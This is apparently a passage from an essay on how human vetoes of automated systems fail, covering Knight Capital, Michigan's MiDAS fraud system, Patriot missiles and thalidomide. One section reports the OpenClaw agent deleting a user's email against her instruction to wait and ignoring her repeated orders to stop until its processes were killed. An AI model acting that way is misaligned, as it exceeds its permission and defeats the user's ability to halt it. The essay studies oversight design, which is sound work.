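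At about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. They referred to the server software and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally did not review messages of this type, and nobody acted on them. The SEC says Knight had not designed them as alerts.

The emails failed because nobody had told Knight's staff that they mattered, not because staff had learned to ignore them, as nurses do with some hospital alarms. The wording may not have helped either, since a reader who knew that Power Peg was obsolete might have been glad to learn that it was disabled. The messages contained no warning that trading was at risk and no request for a reply. Knight had no rule that silence meant consent, but trading began on schedule unless someone intervened, so silence had the same effect.

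Knight had about 180 times as long to respond as Devin's countdown allows, but the time was useless because almost none of it was spent with anyone watching the emails. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the losses, as could having a second person check the installation. The warning may have been harder to spot at the time than it seems now, depending partly on how many similar emails arrived on ordinary days, which the SEC does not report.

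Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the servers were still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

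Knight's attempted repair suggests that the supervisors at the Hoogovens steel plants had good reason to hesitate before intervening. Knight's staff lacked a simple rule about when to disconnect the servers from the market, which the SEC said they needed. Disconnecting would have stopped the losses even if no one understood the cause. Similarly, when a long job goes wrong, an AI agent's user should usually stop the agent before trying to diagnose the fault.

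Knight already had an automatic version of this rule in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down when they exceeded their limits. If the servers had worked the same way, trading would have stopped even with nobody watching.

### Unanswered questionnaires in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit about the system, MiDAS automatically flagged a discrepancy in someone's records, sent the person a questionnaire, determined whether they had committed fraud, and began collecting money from their wages and tax refunds.

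The questionnaire asked for a response within ten days, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, another ruling in the lawsuit. Failure to return it led to a finding of fraud, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud. Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that people then had 30 days to appeal.

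The people who received these notices were the accused, not overseers, and nobody expected them to check the software for mistakes. The case is still relevant because the agency drew an unsupported conclusion from their silence. Someone might stay silent because they are guilty, but they might also have moved house, misunderstood the question or never seen it. A developer who treats an expired countdown as approval makes a similar mistake, but assumes that the silent person is satisfied rather than guilty.

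Teddy Broe was one of the people who did not see the notices. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he explained that the agency had sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency demanded more than $8,000. Broe wrote to explain in April 2015, but the agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late. It decided in his favour in November and returned the money.

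Broe had ten days, compared with 30 seconds in Devin's countdown, but had no reason to check the account. The lawsuit's claimants alleged that many others never received the questionnaires because the agency sent no letter or email telling them to log in.

Grant Bauserman objected in time, but the agency collected the money before considering his evidence. In December 2014, it told him that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website before the deadline. More than six months after the notice, the agency took his tax refund. It later found that he had been entitled to his benefits and had not misled anyone, and repaid him. A developer who offers users a stop button could make the same mistake if the software records the objection but doesn't halt the action.

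The agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The review covered 62,784 cases in which the person had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without an appeal | 40,195 | 22,589 |
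| Findings of fraud reversed | 85% | 44% |

By these figures, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the absence of an appeal was not a reliable sign that a finding was right. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total.

The 85% error rate covers both unanswered questionnaires and cases in which the computer found fraud in people's answers. The investigators may have received stronger cases, which could explain part of the difference between 85% and 44%. Courthouse News reports a figure of 93% from an earlier state review.

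Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. So the software was often right that something was wrong with a claim, but it wrongly inferred dishonest intent, for which a missing answer is especially poor evidence. When someone did not answer, the agency could have tried to contact them another way and left the question of fraud open until it had evidence.

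Failing to respond could hurt the same people again when they sought compensation. After the claimants won a $20 million settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency warned in *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024) that anyone who did not return a signed form by 19 August 2024 might lose their right to a share.

### An inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and she believes her instruction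 was lost in the process.

The incident is useful evidence about stopping an agent, because Yue objected while it was running. Her phone displayed the agent's commands as they ran. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, but it carried on deleting. The incident is not evidence about what silence means, because the agent had been told to ask and wait, and it broke that instruction.

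Yue then ran to the Mac mini running the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she could not stop it until she killed all the processes on the computer. She had noticed the problem, understood it and objected within about a minute of her first message. Her veto latency was longer than that only because the agent did not halt when she objected.

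Yue's messages could stop the agent only if it received them and acted on them, whereas killing its processes would work regardless. She was close enough to run to her computer and do that, but someone on a train could not have stopped the agent from emptying the inbox. An app that lets people start an agent from a phone should therefore also have a button that ends the agent's processes directly.

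The failures happened at different stages, and the people with the most time did not necessarily do best:

| Case | Who knew, and how | Time to object | Effect of doing nothing | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The Patriot crew, from a radar symbol | About one minute | No shot | The crew approved a shot based on a wrong classification |
| F/A-18 | The tactical director, from a false radar track | Very little | No shot while the launchers were on standby; an automatic shot once they were ready | An order to prepare allowed the system to fire |
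| Knight, before the market opened | A group of staff, from 97 emails | About 89 minutes | Trading began | Nobody acted on the emails |
| Knight, after the market opened | Senior staff, from a monitoring screen | Losses grew for about 45 minutes | Trading continued | Staff tried to repair the fault before disconnecting |
| Michigan | The accused, from questionnaires and notices | 10 days to answer, then 30 to appeal | A finding of fraud, then collection | Some people did not see the notices, and a timely protest did not stop collection |
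| Yue's inbox | Yue, from messages on her phone | None before the deletions began | Deletion continued | The agent ignored her orders to stop |

### Why successful vetoes are hard to find

Accident reports cannot show how often a veto works, because an objection that prevents an accident usually leaves nothing to investigate. Suppose one overseer stops 99 of every 100 harmful actions and another stops only one. An investigator who studied a single accident from each would find in both cases that the overseer had received a notice and the harmful action went ahead.

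The Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends heavily on what the accidents are compared with. US Patriot units fired 11 times and hit friendly aircraft twice, which Hawley's 2007 report gives as a rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board points out that with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot units, there may have been millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare failure could produce a few accidents.

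Neither comparison measures how well the operators checked the system. That would require knowing how often the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft and how often the crew held their fire when it did. A crew who waited and saw the symbol change might have thought the error too minor to report. Hawley mentions anecdotes of close calls during the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot was also used in automatic mode. None ended in an accident, and the Army was more confident in the system after the war.

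A veto did work in the well-known case of the drug thalidomide. In 1960, US law allowed a company to start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of the drug's safety was inadequate. She repeatedly asked the company for more, and each time the 60 days started again. While the application was still pending, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application in 1962.

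Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. Some American children were harmed because the company had already given the drug to doctors for trials, which Kelsey's objections did not prevent.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. She only had to decide that the application did not contain enough evidence, and the rules let her stop the deadline from running for that reason. Devin's button similarly lets an unsure user hold a plan. But Kelsey was a trained reviewer whose job was to read applications, and she had weeks for each one.

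Her objections are famous because the drug caused a disaster in countries where nobody had stopped it. If it had been sold nowhere, they might have looked like needless delay. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a company could sell a new drug, instead of relying on future reviewers to be as persistent as she was.

A company that deploys AI agents could keep better records of successful vetoes by saving the action an agent was about to take whenever a user stops it. Experts could then grade those actions along with the ones that went ahead.
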